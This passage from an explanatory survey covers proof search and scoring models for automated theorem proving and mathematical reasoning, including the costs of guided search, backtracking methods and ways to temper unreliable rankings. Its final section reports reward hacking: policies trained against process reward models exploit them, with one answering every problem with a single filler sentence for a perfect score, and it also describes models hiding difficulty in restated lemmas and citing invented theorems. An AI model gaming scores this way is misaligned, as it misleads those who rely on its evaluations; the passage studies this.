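Here P is the probability the policy assigns to the tactic, n is the number of visits to that tactic, N is the number of visits to all tactics for that goal, and c is a constant. Suppose c = 1 and N = 9. A tactic with P = 0.6, eight visits and Q = 0.1 scores 0.3, while one with P = 0.1, one visit and Q = 0.3 scores 0.45, so the search chooses the second. The bonus is larger for tactics with few visits, so a low estimate from the critic only delays a tactic.

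The program prunes tactics that leave a failed goal, but it has no certificate that the goal is unprovable. The policy samples only a few of the unlimited number of possible tactics, and one it didn't sample might have worked.

Lample and colleagues measured the critic's contribution in Metamath, a proof system whose only rule is substitution, and in Equations, their own system for proving identities and inequalities. They also tried hard targets, which are 0 for every goal that the search had not proved. The table gives the percentage of theorems proved, within eight attempts for Metamath and at any time during training for Equations:

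| | Critic with search estimates | Critic with hard targets | No critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath, validation set | 68.6 | 67.6 | 64.8 |
| Metamath, test set | 57.4 | 57.4 | 52.2 |
| Equations | 78.1 | 63.1 | 65.6 |

The version without a critic gave every open goal the value 0.5, so a partial proof with k open goals scored 0.5ᵏ, and partial proofs with fewer open goals scored higher. The critic improved on this baseline by 4 to 12 points. Some of the gain may be indirect, because each version also trained its policy on the proofs it found.

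Hard targets treat a goal that has not been proved yet as unprovable. In Equations, using a critic trained this way gave worse results than using no critic, and Lample and colleagues conclude that the targets were too pessimistic. They did not run this comparison in Lean.

### AlphaProof and its successors

AlphaProof, the best-known later system, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The company published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) present an open prover whose search closely follows AlphaProof's.

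NanoProof's critic predicts the negative of the remaining proof depth, so higher values are better. If a tactic leaves two goals whose proofs have depths 2 and 5, the proof of the original goal has depth 6. An extra easy goal doesn't lower this value, but it does lower the product in the Meta prover unless that goal's value is 1. The reward therefore favours proofs that split into many short branches.

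A dead end has no proof, so it has no proof depth. The critic learns from human proofs in Lean's mathematics library and from proofs the prover found. Its training data therefore contain no dead ends, as was true of the Sokoban value function described earlier. The critic will still output a finite depth for a false goal, but nothing in its training makes that estimate reliable.

Kripner and Straka discard a tactic when it produces a goal that already appears on the path leading to it. This removed 18% of otherwise valid tactics in a typical run. Unlike deleting failed goals, this can't lose the only proof, because any proof of the repeated goal would also work at its first appearance. In one run, their program also removed unnecessary steps from 59% of the proofs it found that were longer than one tactic, although Lean had accepted all those steps as correct.

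NanoProof solved 50.8% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of competition and undergraduate problems, within 16 attempts. The Meta prover had solved 41.0% within 64 attempts. The two systems differ in too many ways for this comparison to show the critic's effect, and Kripner and Straka lacked the computing power to test most components separately.

Other provers use different training targets. *HunyuanProver* (2024) has one critic trained on whether a goal led to a proof and another that predicts the number of remaining steps. The value function in *Compile to Compress* (2026) scores whole draft proofs, which a model revises after error messages. It learns from pairs of drafts which one is more promising.

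Some of the strongest results come from provers without a trained critic. Kripner and Straka cite BFS-Prover, which solved 72.95% of miniF2F's test problems with a large pretrained policy and best-first search. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that doesn't use a search tree. The program lets a general language model edit a Lean file, shows the model the errors and open goals, and continues until a validator accepts the proof or the run reaches its spending limit. With GPT-5.5, it solved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an American undergraduate competition. A strong policy can evidently succeed without a trained critic, but these results don't show whether adding one would make the same policy cheaper to run.

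### Disproof as a certificate

A prover can sometimes show that a goal is a dead end by proving its negation. If Lean accepts a proof that a statement is false, and Lean's rules are consistent, then the statement has no proof, because a proof of it would give a contradiction. The disproof therefore certifies the dead end for every policy and every budget.

After `left` in the example, the goal is n % 2 = 0 for an arbitrary n. The program should negate the full claim that every n is even, and it can prove that negation with n = 1. It can't prove the direct negation, n % 2 ≠ 0, because n might be 2.

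If a goal's hypotheses contradict each other, both the goal and its negation follow from them, so a proof of the negation doesn't make the goal a dead end. A valid counterexample must satisfy every hypothesis and violate the claim. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026), a language model's request to abandon a goal as unprovable must include such counterexamples, and the system rejects the request if they fail a check. The model may also abandon a goal for being much harder than an earlier one, but for that it needs only an explanation.

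One disproved goal makes a state a dead end, because the proof needs all the state's goals. The earlier goal that led to the disproved one may still be provable. For example, disproving "every n is even" rules out starting with `left`, but the solver can still prove the original statement by cases.

Provers attempt disproofs at different stages. AlphaProof attempts them on whole problems. During training, it tried to prove or disprove millions of statements, many of which a language model had translated from ordinary mathematical text.

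AlphaProof Nexus, a later Google DeepMind system, applies disproof to intermediate goals (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*). A language model writes a proof with gaps and sends each gap to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. The language model receives the disproofs and failures when it revises its plan. The full system also stores every proved or disproved goal so that later attempts don't have to settle it again. It solved nine of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators.

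False intermediate claims are common. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) plans a proof as a set of lemmas and tries to prove each separately. On 292 of the 672 PutnamBench problems (43%), it disproved one to four of its own lemmas while revising the plan. Each disproof comes with a diagnosis and a suggested fix, such as adding a missing hypothesis, so the program can repair the faulty lemma and those that depend on it without starting again.

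The program built by Moalla and colleagues can submit a disproof of the original statement where the benchmark supports it. They ran it on 236 targets from a public collection of formalised open problems. It settled eight of them and also found short disproofs of several statements that had been formalised incorrectly. For example, the formal version of the Poincaré conjecture lacked a hypothesis, so the program's disproof of it was correct but did not refute the conjecture itself, which is a proved theorem.

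### Goals that are neither proved nor disproved

When a prover finds neither a proof nor a disproof, the goal may be true but hard to prove, false but hard to refute, or impossible to either prove or disprove. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that has checkable rules and can express basic arithmetic contains statements of the third kind. Searching for disproofs is therefore a safe way to detect dead ends, but it can't be a perfect one, because these goals are dead ends that have no disproof.

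Unlike classical planning, where a perfect dead-end detector exists but may take exponential time, proof search in general can't have one, however much computation is available. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no algorithm can decide for every logical statement whether it has a proof, and the same limit applies to systems as expressive as Lean.

Many proof searches fail only because their budget is small. AlphaProof Nexus typically allows AlphaProof 400 search steps per goal. In one example, on a question about sums of numbers with restricted digits, AlphaProof proved three of four lemmas and failed on the last. The language model broke that lemma into smaller pieces, and after several more edits AlphaProof proved every lemma, including the one it had failed on. A program that treated the failure as a dead end would have discarded a working plan. The instructions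 to the models that rank unfinished proofs therefore include a warning that a failure by AlphaProof doesn't make a plan bad.

Moalla and colleagues' program solved more statements when it had a larger budget. On 100 research-level statements with known solutions, it solved 50 with the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash at a limit of about $0.30 per problem, and 64 at a limit of $4.89. With GPT-5.6 Sol it solved 78, so a current model could solve at least 28 of the 50 statements that were unsolved at the lowest limit. The longest successful attempt in their experiments ran for 95 hours.

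Progress on most of a proof's goals can also be misleading. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined highly rated unfinished proofs of problems that their system had failed to solve. Often the language model had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, even when told not to. Proving every other goal then brings the system no closer to a solution. In other cases, the plan relied on theorems that the model had made up but presented as known.

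### Remembering why an attempt failed

After a rejected submission, Moalla and colleagues' program has a language model summarise what went wrong so that the next round can avoid it, but the summary may be mistaken. hopCoP, the prover in *Constraint Learning for Non-Confluent Proof Search* (Rawson, Eisenhofer and Kovács, 2026), contains no trained model and instead derives the reason for a failure by logic, much as clause learning does in planning.

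hopCoP builds a proof as a tree and has to close every branch by finding a contradiction on it. Branches can share variables, so closing one branch may fix a variable in a way that makes another impossible to close. In the paper's example, an open branch contains R(x, y). Two known facts could contradict it, one if x = d and the other if y = c. But the prover has already set x = c and y = d to close earlier branches, so it is stuck.

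A simple backtracking prover undoes its latest choice and tries an alternative. If that choice concerned an unrelated branch, the prover soon gets stuck at R(x, y) again for the same reason. hopCoP records the conflict as a constraint:

R(x, y) in this position, x = c, y = d

It backtracks until at least one of the three no longer holds, then avoids every partial proof that combines them. This constraint applies no matter how the unrelated branches were closed, so it can rule out many partial proofs.

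hopCoP searches with a limit on the length of a branch. Rawson and colleagues prove that if a proof exists within the limit, the constraints never prevent the program from finding one. If the constraints eventually rule out every possibility, no proof exists within that limit. The theorem may still have a longer proof, so the program raises the limit and discards its constraints, which might be wrong for longer proofs.

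They compared hopCoP with meanCoP, a similar prover without constraint learning. On one puzzle whose proof needs a limit of 8, meanCoP took 6,445,008 steps to establish that no proof existed at 7, while hopCoP took 48,517. At a limit of 6 the two were about equal, and at 3 hopCoP needed 89 steps to meanCoP's 24. The next table gives the number of theorems proved in five collections of problems, with ten seconds allowed per problem. The version of meanCoP with restricted backtracking skips many alternatives when it backtracks, so it can miss proofs.

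| Collection | meanCoP | meanCoP with restricted backtracking | hopCoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2k | 795 | 878 | **1,050** |
| Miz40 | 7,592 | 9,748 | **13,040** |
| Bushy | 480 | 562 | **589** |
| Chainy | 157 | **337** | 203 |
| TPTP | 3,578 | 3,283 | **4,026** |

hopCoP beat ordinary meanCoP on every collection, although it performs fewer steps per second. On Chainy, however, restricted backtracking proved far more theorems than either complete method. With only ten seconds per problem, a guarantee of eventually finding a proof can be worth less than moving on quickly.

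## Why searching more can give worse results

The provers in the previous section generally solved more problems with a larger search budget. But when a search uses a learned score to decide which states to keep, a larger budget can make it solve fewer problems than a simpler method would, because each extra candidate is another chance for the score to be badly wrong.

### Guided search against repeated sampling

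In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, which generates complete solutions independently and prunes nothing. They trained and tested two 7-billion-parameter solvers, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K (Cobbe and colleagues' school-level word problems) and MATH (problems at five levels of difficulty). They also tested DeepSeekMath on Level 4 alone and on Level 5 alone, each time leaving that level out of the training data.

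One of the scoring models was an outcome-supervised value model, trained on 50 or 100 finished solutions per problem, with each solution's outcome copied to all its prefixes. Yu and colleagues call the other a PRM, but it was trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, which come from counting successful completions. It is therefore also a value model, and the experiment doesn't show how a model of step correctness would have done. The labels were also noisy and sometimes missing, and Yu and colleagues suspect this is why the second model was weaker than the first.

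In the main comparison, the beam holds b states. The solver writes eight continuations of each, and the program keeps the best b of the 8b candidates. The sample size is the number of finished solutions, which is b for beam search and the number of attempts for repeated sampling. The measure is coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution has the right answer.

This table shows by how many percentage points guided search with DeepSeekMath was ahead of repeated sampling (+) or behind it (−) on MATH:

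| Test problems | Outcome-supervised, size 1 | Outcome-supervised, size 32 | Math-Shepherd labels, size 1 | Math-Shepherd labels, size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, not in training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
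| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Guided search did better than repeated sampling in every row at sample size 1 and worse in every row at 32. Its coverage still rose with the sample size, but much more slowly than that of repeated sampling. The losses were generally larger on harder problems, where search should be most useful.

The comparison gives guided search an advantage, because it generates eight candidates for every state it keeps. At sample size 32, it therefore generated about eight times as much text as repeated sampling and still solved fewer problems. Its finished solutions can also share most of their text. Unlike independent attempts, which each have their own first step, all 32 solutions in a beam may descend from the same one, and if that step is a mistake, they probably all fail.

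Coverage, however, favours repeated sampling. It counts a problem as solved if any of the solutions is right, so it measures what a program could achieve with an exact check on final answers. A program that must pick one answer without such a check may lose part of that advantage. Guided search can also keep its lead at larger budgets. Wang, Zhou and colleagues' value-guided search beat majority voting, and Zhou and colleagues' prefix-gain model kept improving up to 100 continuations per stage.

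### Where the failed searches went wrong

A guided search can fail because the solver never writes a good candidate or because the program discards every good one. To separate the two causes, Yu and colleagues examined searches that used the outcome-supervised model to keep 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They had the solver complete each candidate 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and called a candidate valid if at least one completion reached the right answer. In 77–89% of the failed searches, depending on the setting, the program had at some step dropped every valid candidate.

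This test misses some feasible states, because a run of failures doesn't prove a dead end. If the solver succeeds from a state 5% of the time, all 16 completions fail 44% of the time. Some of the states the program kept may therefore have been feasible, and some searches that seemed to contain no valid candidate may have contained one. The percentages are rough, but selection is probably the main cause of failure, since it accounts for more than three quarters of the failures in every setting.

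Yu and colleagues also looked at the first selection step alone, with up to 256 candidates. With more candidates, more problems had at least one valid candidate, but the share of problems for which the program kept a valid one barely rose, levelled off or fell. In complete searches with a beam of eight, more candidates per step also did not improve coverage and sometimes reduced it.

### How a good candidate loses its place

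A scoring model that is right about most pairs of candidates can still drop the one that matters. Suppose that exactly one of K candidates is valid and that it outranks a randomly chosen invalid one 90% of the time. The expected number of invalid candidates ranked above it is

0.1 × (K − 1)

This is 6.3 for K = 64 and 25.5 for K = 256. A beam of eight keeps the valid candidate only if at most seven others rank above it. If the scores of valid and invalid candidates follow bell curves of equal width, the valid candidate survives about 74% of the time at K = 64 and 47% at K = 256.

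This calculation assumes that the number of valid candidates stays the same as K grows. That is realistic if the solver can produce only one valid next step and the program removes duplicates, as Yu and colleagues' program does where it can. But if the solver draws candidates independently and one in 64 is valid, 256 candidates contain four valid ones on average. With four valid candidates and the same bell curves, the chance that at least one survives is about 92%, so the larger pool helps.

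Extra candidates can still do harm in that case if the model scores some invalid candidates above every valid one. Suppose it does this for 4% of invalid candidates. Among 64 candidates there are two or three of these, which leaves room in the beam for valid ones. Among 256 there are about ten, enough to fill the beam.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, prove a general version of this for a search that keeps only the highest-scoring state. They treat a score as the true value plus a bounded bias and random noise, which is independent for each candidate and follows a bell curve. With m feasible candidates and n dead ends, the search picks a dead end with probability at least

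Φ(a)ᵐ × [1 − Φ(a + g)ⁿ]

for any number a. Here Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a, and g is the largest lead, before noise, of any feasible candidate over any dead end, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The first factor is the chance that the noise leaves every feasible candidate below some cutoff, and the second is the chance that it lifts at least one dead end above that cutoff. With one feasible candidate and g = 2, the best choice of a gives a failure probability of at least 16% for ten dead ends and 45% for a hundred.

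A beam of width w fails in this way only if at least w dead ends exceed the cutoff, so a wider beam tolerates more outliers. But the search runs this risk at every step. If it has a 3% chance of losing its last feasible state at each step, it has a 40% chance of keeping one for 30 steps.

### Small errors over a long solution

Random outliers are not the only danger. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a small, regular error can build up over a long answer even when the program chooses steps at random instead of taking the highest score. Their basic method builds an answer one step at a time, choosing each next step with probability proportional to

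(the model's probability of the step) × (the score of the resulting state)

With exact values as scores, the program produces right answers in the same proportions as the language model does, and no wrong ones.

In the three-letter example from the first section, the model writes a, b or c at random and a string is right if it contains no c, so the program should produce all strings of a's and b's equally often. Suppose the score is exact except that it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the last letter is a. The program then writes a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) at each position, instead of 1/2.

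For ε = 0.1, the probability of an a is 52.4%. A string of 100 letters then contains about 52 a's on average instead of 50, which is hard to notice because the number normally varies by about 5. A string of 10,000 letters contains about 5,238 instead of 5,000, and the normal variation is only 50. The expected excess grows in proportion to the length H, but the normal variation grows only with √H. The ratio of the excess to the normal variation therefore grows as ε√H, until the actual and correct distributions barely overlap.

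Every string the program produces in this example is still correct, because any string containing c still scores 0. The error affects which correct strings it produces. This doesn't matter to someone who needs a single solution, but it does matter when the program should produce varied software test cases or follow a particular distribution.

A score can also lag one step behind the text. In another of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, the program should write bits that are each 1 with probability 73%. The score of a string is the correct score for that string without its last bit. This score is never wrong by more than a factor of two, but it doesn't help the program choose the current bit, so each bit is 1 only half the time. One step later, the score reflects whether that bit was a good choice, and a program able to go back could use this information.

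Beam search can fail even when the scores are exact values. In one example with partial credit, the policy writes a 40-bit answer by choosing each bit at random. An answer that begins with 1 always earns 2⁻¹⁹, about two millionths of full credit. An answer that begins with 0 earns full credit if its last 20 bits are all 0, and nothing otherwise. The value is therefore 2⁻¹⁹ after an initial 1 and 2⁻²⁰ after an initial 0, and it stays the same until the search reaches the last 20 bits. By then, states that begin with 1 have filled any beam of practical width, so the search ends with almost no credit.

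A program that chooses steps in proportion to the same scores begins with 0 a third of the time, and when it does, it always earns full credit. Beam search fails here because the score is the average result from a state. If the score were the best result still achievable, even a beam of width one would succeed.

### A search that can go back

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), lets the program delete its latest step. It generalises a method that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for drawing random solutions with the help of approximate counts. The program works as follows:

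1. Start with the problem alone.
2. Give each possible next step a weight, which is the model's probability of the step times the score of the resulting state.
3. Give the option of deleting the latest step a weight equal to the score of the current state. At the start there is nothing to delete. At a finished answer, deleting is the only option.
4. With probability 1/2, do nothing. Otherwise, choose one of the options with probability proportional to its weight.
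5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. If the result is a finished answer, return it, and if not, run the program again.

The program does nothing half the time so that the long-run behaviour of the walk settles down. The backtracking corrects for scores that were too high. Suppose the current state has a score of 0.8, but the weights of its next steps add up to only 0.1. When the program moves, it goes back with probability 0.8/0.9, or 89%. If all the next states score 0, it always goes back.

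In the long run, the program adds each step as often as it deletes it. Since it can reach or leave a finished answer only by adding or deleting the answer's last step, the time it spends there depends only on the model's probability of the whole answer and on the answer's score. If that final score comes from an exact check, the errors in all the earlier scores cancel out. In the three-letter example, the program would produce every string without a c equally often, even though the score favours a.

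However, backtracking takes time. With exact values, the weights of the next steps add up to the score of the current state, so the program goes back as often as it goes forward. It therefore needs about H² moves to get H steps from its starting point.

The main theorem requires an exact check on finished answers and intermediate scores that are all within a factor of 1 + ε of the true values. The number of moves per run is then of the order of

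H² × (1 + ε)⁴ × log(1/δ)

apart from smaller logarithmic factors. Each run ends at a finished answer with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), and the distribution of those answers differs from the correct one by at most δ. Including repeated runs, the total is about H³ moves, and a known refinement reduces it to about H².

When answers are simply right or wrong, scores can stay within a fixed factor of the true values only if they separate dead ends from feasible states perfectly. A dead end has value 0, and no positive number is within a fixed factor of 0, so the score must be 0 at every dead end and positive at every feasible state. The scores of feasible states can still be inaccurate, within that factor.

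A further theorem replaces this condition with a limit on the average error, weighted by how often correct answers pass through each state, and does not require an exact final check. But the program then needs far more moves, on the order of H⁵, and the guarantee is weaker. The program may produce some answers too rarely, but for all except a fraction δ of the correct distribution, it reduces an answer's probability by at most a factor of 48H(1 + ε)²/δ.

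Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that some more familiar kinds of accuracy, such as a limit on the absolute difference between score and value, are not enough for any efficient algorithm. A model whose scores are always within 0.01 of the true value can still give the same score to a dead end and to a state whose value is one in a million. Training a value model on squared error does not by itself guarantee anything stronger.

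The experiments used trained value models on small tasks:

| Task | Result of backtracking, compared with only moving forward |
|---|---|
| Strings without c | Closer to the correct distribution, with a larger advantage on longer strings |
| Strings whose value is hard to learn at some positions | Less running time to find a right answer, with a larger advantage on longer strings |
| Completing sequences of brackets | No setting of two block-based methods was better in both accuracy and variety |
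| Writing test cases for a Python function | Error in the distribution of lengths 69.8 instead of 92.2, and little difference in object types or variety |
| Writing a sentence without the letter e | More coherent according to GPT-4o-mini, without a trained value model |

The theorem assumes that the programs keep walking for a fixed number of moves, but in these experiments they stopped as soon as they reached a finished answer. Stopping early saves time but can distort the distribution, so the guarantee does not cover the tested version. Backtracking also used more computation on most tasks. The results show that backtracking helps with imperfect scores, but none of the tasks involved mathematical reasoning, so they do not show whether it would reverse the losses on MATH.

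*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the method to image generation and to planning for several robots. In image generation, moving back and forth kept improving results with more computation after one-way guidance had stopped improving them.

### Relying less on the ranking

A response that takes less compute is to keep beam search but not always select the highest-scoring candidates. Yu and colleagues selected candidates at random, with probability proportional to e^(score/T), where a larger T makes the choice more even. They measured how often this kept at least one valid candidate when there was one. With T = 10 and a beam of eight, that rate rose by 1.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 in both settings where the test level was missing from training.

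At T = 10, scores between 0 and 1 have little effect on selection. A state that scores 0.9 is only about 8% more likely to be chosen than one that scores 0.1. So on the hardest problems, eight nearly random candidates were more likely to include a valid one than the eight with the highest scores. Many of the top-ranked candidates were probably similar and shared the same mistake. These figures describe single selection steps, and Yu and colleagues did not report complete searches with this change.

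Joo and Klabjan address the similarity directly. If two states resemble each other, the model is likely to misjudge both in the same way. They therefore choose the group of states that maximises

(sum of the scores) − B × √(sum of the similarities over all ordered pairs, including each state with itself)

where similarity runs from 0 to 1 and B reflects how unreliable the scores are. For two identical states the root is √4 = 2, and for two unrelated ones it is √2, about 1.41. With B = 0.5, an unrelated state can therefore replace a duplicate as long as its score is less than 0.29 lower. If the model's errors vary smoothly between similar states, the formula gives a lower bound on the group's true total value.

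They tested this with two small solvers and the same scoring model throughout. These are accuracies on 500 MATH problems with 16 or 64 parallel attempts:

| Solver | Attempts | Best-of-N | Ordinary guided beam search | With the similarity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
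| Phi-3.5-mini | 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Ordinary guided search was no better than best-of-N in three of the four rows. Adding the penalty improved guided search in all four, by 0.6 to 4.4 points. Joo and Klabjan report much larger average gains of 17–35%, but these are relative gains and also include the AIME competitions. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, and a rise from 4.4% to 8.9% counts as a gain of about 100%. The penalty added less than 0.3% to the running time.

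### Estimating how uncertain a score is

A scoring model is most likely to be wrong about states unlike its training data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) therefore train a value model with ten components that share most of their network. Each component starts with a different random error. Training gradually removes these errors on familiar kinds of state, but they remain on unfamiliar ones, so the components disagree there.

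To choose a state, the program draws a random mixture of the components and takes the state with the highest score under that mixture. It repeats this until it has enough different states. For example, suppose one state's score averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, while another's averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the less certain state scores higher in about 31% of draws, although ranking by average score would always put it second.

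With Mistral as the solver, coverage on GSM8K was as follows:

| Sample size | Repeated sampling | Ordinary value-guided search | Uncertainty-aware search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% | 90.5% |

The new method removes most of the loss at 16 solutions, but it only catches up with repeated sampling, which generates about an eighth as much text. At sample size 1 (first row), guided search generates about as much text for its single solution as repeated sampling does for eight, and those eight include a right answer for 84.7% of the problems. The earlier gains from guided search at this size are therefore useful mainly when there is no way to pick the right answer out of the eight.

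*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates uncertainty without training a new scoring model. The method scores each state several times, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and measures how much the scores vary. In one example, a step with a calculation error scored higher than a correct step (0.85 versus 0.76), but its scores also varied more (a variance of 0.032 versus 0.001).

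Their program scores uncertain states again if they might compete with the best reliable one, then generates more continuations from states with higher average scores. In one version the limits are fixed, and in another a small network trained by reinforcement learning adjusts them during the search. Writing one step takes about as long as 18 scorings, and the comparison counts the extra scorings toward the budget.

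The next table gives accuracies averaged over 15 combinations of solver and scoring model and over budgets from 4 to 256 candidates. Among the existing methods, REBASE gives higher-scoring states more continuations, DVTS runs several separate searches in parallel, and DORA divides the budget among different lines of reasoning.

| Method | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 64.6% | 10.6% |
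| Best-of-N | 64.1% | 10.6% |
| REBASE | 65.7% | 12.2% |
| DVTS | 66.5% | 12.3% |
| DORA | 68.8% | 13.6% |
| Uncertainty-aware, fixed limits | 70.6% | 15.9% |
| Uncertainty-aware, learned limits | 72.4% | 17.4% |

Song and colleagues also tested the fixed-limit version without its uncertainty estimates. Accuracy on MATH fell from 64.5% to 57.7% with Llama-3.1-8B as the solver and a scoring model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, but only from 87.7% to 85.6% with a Qwen solver and a Qwen scoring model. The estimates thus helped more when the solver and scoring model came from different sources, which fits the idea that unfamiliar text causes many of the errors.

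The theory behind the method is less convincing than these results. Song and colleagues prove that the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of steps T for ordinary search, but only as √(T log T) for theirs. The proof for their method assumes that the average of many scorings equals the true value, and that the program scores states more often as the search goes on. It also adds a bonus for uncertainty, but the bonus is the same for every candidate at a given step, so it doesn't change their order. The loss shrinks because averaging removes random variation. If the model consistently overrates a type of mistake, the average is wrong too and the guarantee no longer applies.

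### Scores that add up instead of averaging

Hong, Yu and Pan (2026), in *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search*, train a scoring model in which successes add up, whereas a value model averages them. A right final answer counts 10 and a wrong one 0.1, and the score of every earlier state should equal the sum of the scores of the states that follow it. They call this sum a flow, by analogy with water dividing among channels. Since no one can list every possible next step, they train on a sparse tree, built from 16 solutions per problem with extra branches at about half the steps. If F is the score, the training loss at a state s is

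(log F(s) − log of the sum of F over the recorded next states)²

plus a term that ties the scores of finished answers to 10 or 0.1.

If one of ten recorded branches below a state succeeds, the sum is 10.9, and if all ten fail, it is 1. The corresponding average success rates are 0.1 and 0, which are much closer together relative to the errors of a typical value model. The flow score therefore better indicates whether a solution exists below a state. It still isn't a dead-end detector, because it depends on which branches are in the training data, and a hundred failures add up to 10, as much as one success.

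Hong and colleagues compared it with a value model and with a model trained on pairs of states, all built on the same 1.5-billion-parameter network. Each model picked one of N finished solutions to 500 MATH problems:

| Scoring model | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on pairs | 63.6% | 66.2% | 67.0% | 67.4% |
| Value model | 67.1% | 71.6% | 73.5% | 73.8% |
| Flow model | 66.0% | 70.1% | 72.2% | 74.6% |

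The value model was ahead up to N = 8, and the flow model's lead at 16 amounts to four problems. The difference was clearer on a small set of hard problems that a version of the solver trained by reinforcement learning never solved in 16 attempts. On these, the flow model picked a correct solution 6.9% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the other two models and 2.7% for random choice. The two conventional models were apparently rejecting rare correct solutions.

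In these experiments, the flow model scored only finished solutions, for which its training target is whether the answer is right. Despite the method's name, the experiments did not include a step-by-step tree search. The results suggest that training on sums may make a model less likely to reject unusual solutions, but the experiments did not test whether the model's scores would stop a beam search from pruning those solutions before they are finished.

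## What process reward models reward when they are optimised against

Even if a search program ranks texts badly, it can only choose among those its policy already generates. Reinforcement learning changes what the policy generates. The policy produces solutions, a scoring model rates them, and each update makes the highly rated ones more likely, including any that the scoring model overrates.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on Lightman and colleagues' human labels, then used it both to select solutions and to train a policy. When the PRM selected from 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, it picked a correct one for 62.6% of the problems, compared with 57.4% for majority voting. But when they trained a policy to maximise the sum of the PRM's step scores, training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the policy's average score on five mathematics tests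 had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training.

### Why training finds errors that selection misses

Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, use a standard formula to show how sensitive the result is to overrated text. If β is the weight of the penalty, the policy with the best balance of score and penalty writes a text with probability proportional to

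(its original probability) × e^(score/β)

Suppose that once in a million attempts the original policy writes a worthless text that scores 0.9, and everything else it writes scores 0.1. A program that picks the best of 100 attempts will select this text on about one problem in 10,000. With β = 0.05, the formula multiplies the odds of the text by e¹⁶, or about nine million, so the optimal policy writes it about 90% of the time.

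Real training may never reach that optimum, but it could do so through small changes in style that each raise the score a little, without having to find the finished text by chance. Training also draws many samples. Cheng and colleagues generated 512 solutions per update, or about 12,800 before the collapse.

### Three levels of pressure

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which looks for the first wrong step, and two sizes of a Skywork model, which predicts success and so is a value model in the sense used here. They first edited existing solutions, then searched for inputs that inflate a model's score, and finally trained policies on the score alone.

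For the first test, GPT-4o edited solutions from ProcessBench or the questions that went with them. These are the average changes in score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Edit | Qwen, 7 billion | Skywork, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
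| Question swapped for an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording barely changes either model's scores, which is the correct behaviour. Swapping the question should lower the score sharply, since a calculation of how far Jeff walks to work can't answer a question about the length of a rope. Tiwari and colleagues write that the Qwen model mostly kept its high scores after the swap, while the Skywork model's scores typically fell by about 0.8. But the averages they report show a larger drop for Qwen, so it is unclear which model handles the swap better. Both average drops are well below what they should be for a solution to the wrong problem.

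The second test was a search for short additions that make a flawed solution score well. On eight flawed solutions not used in the search, the best addition raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's average rose only from 0.32 to 0.39. No addition raised the Qwen model's average by more than about 0.02. Tiwari and colleagues think this is because they scored a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so raising one step's score doesn't help if another stays low.

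In the third test, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters trained on AIME 2024 problems with the scoring model's score as its only reward. The reported scores were above 0.9, with accuracy below 4%. With the smaller Skywork model, the policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. With the Qwen model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy answered every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

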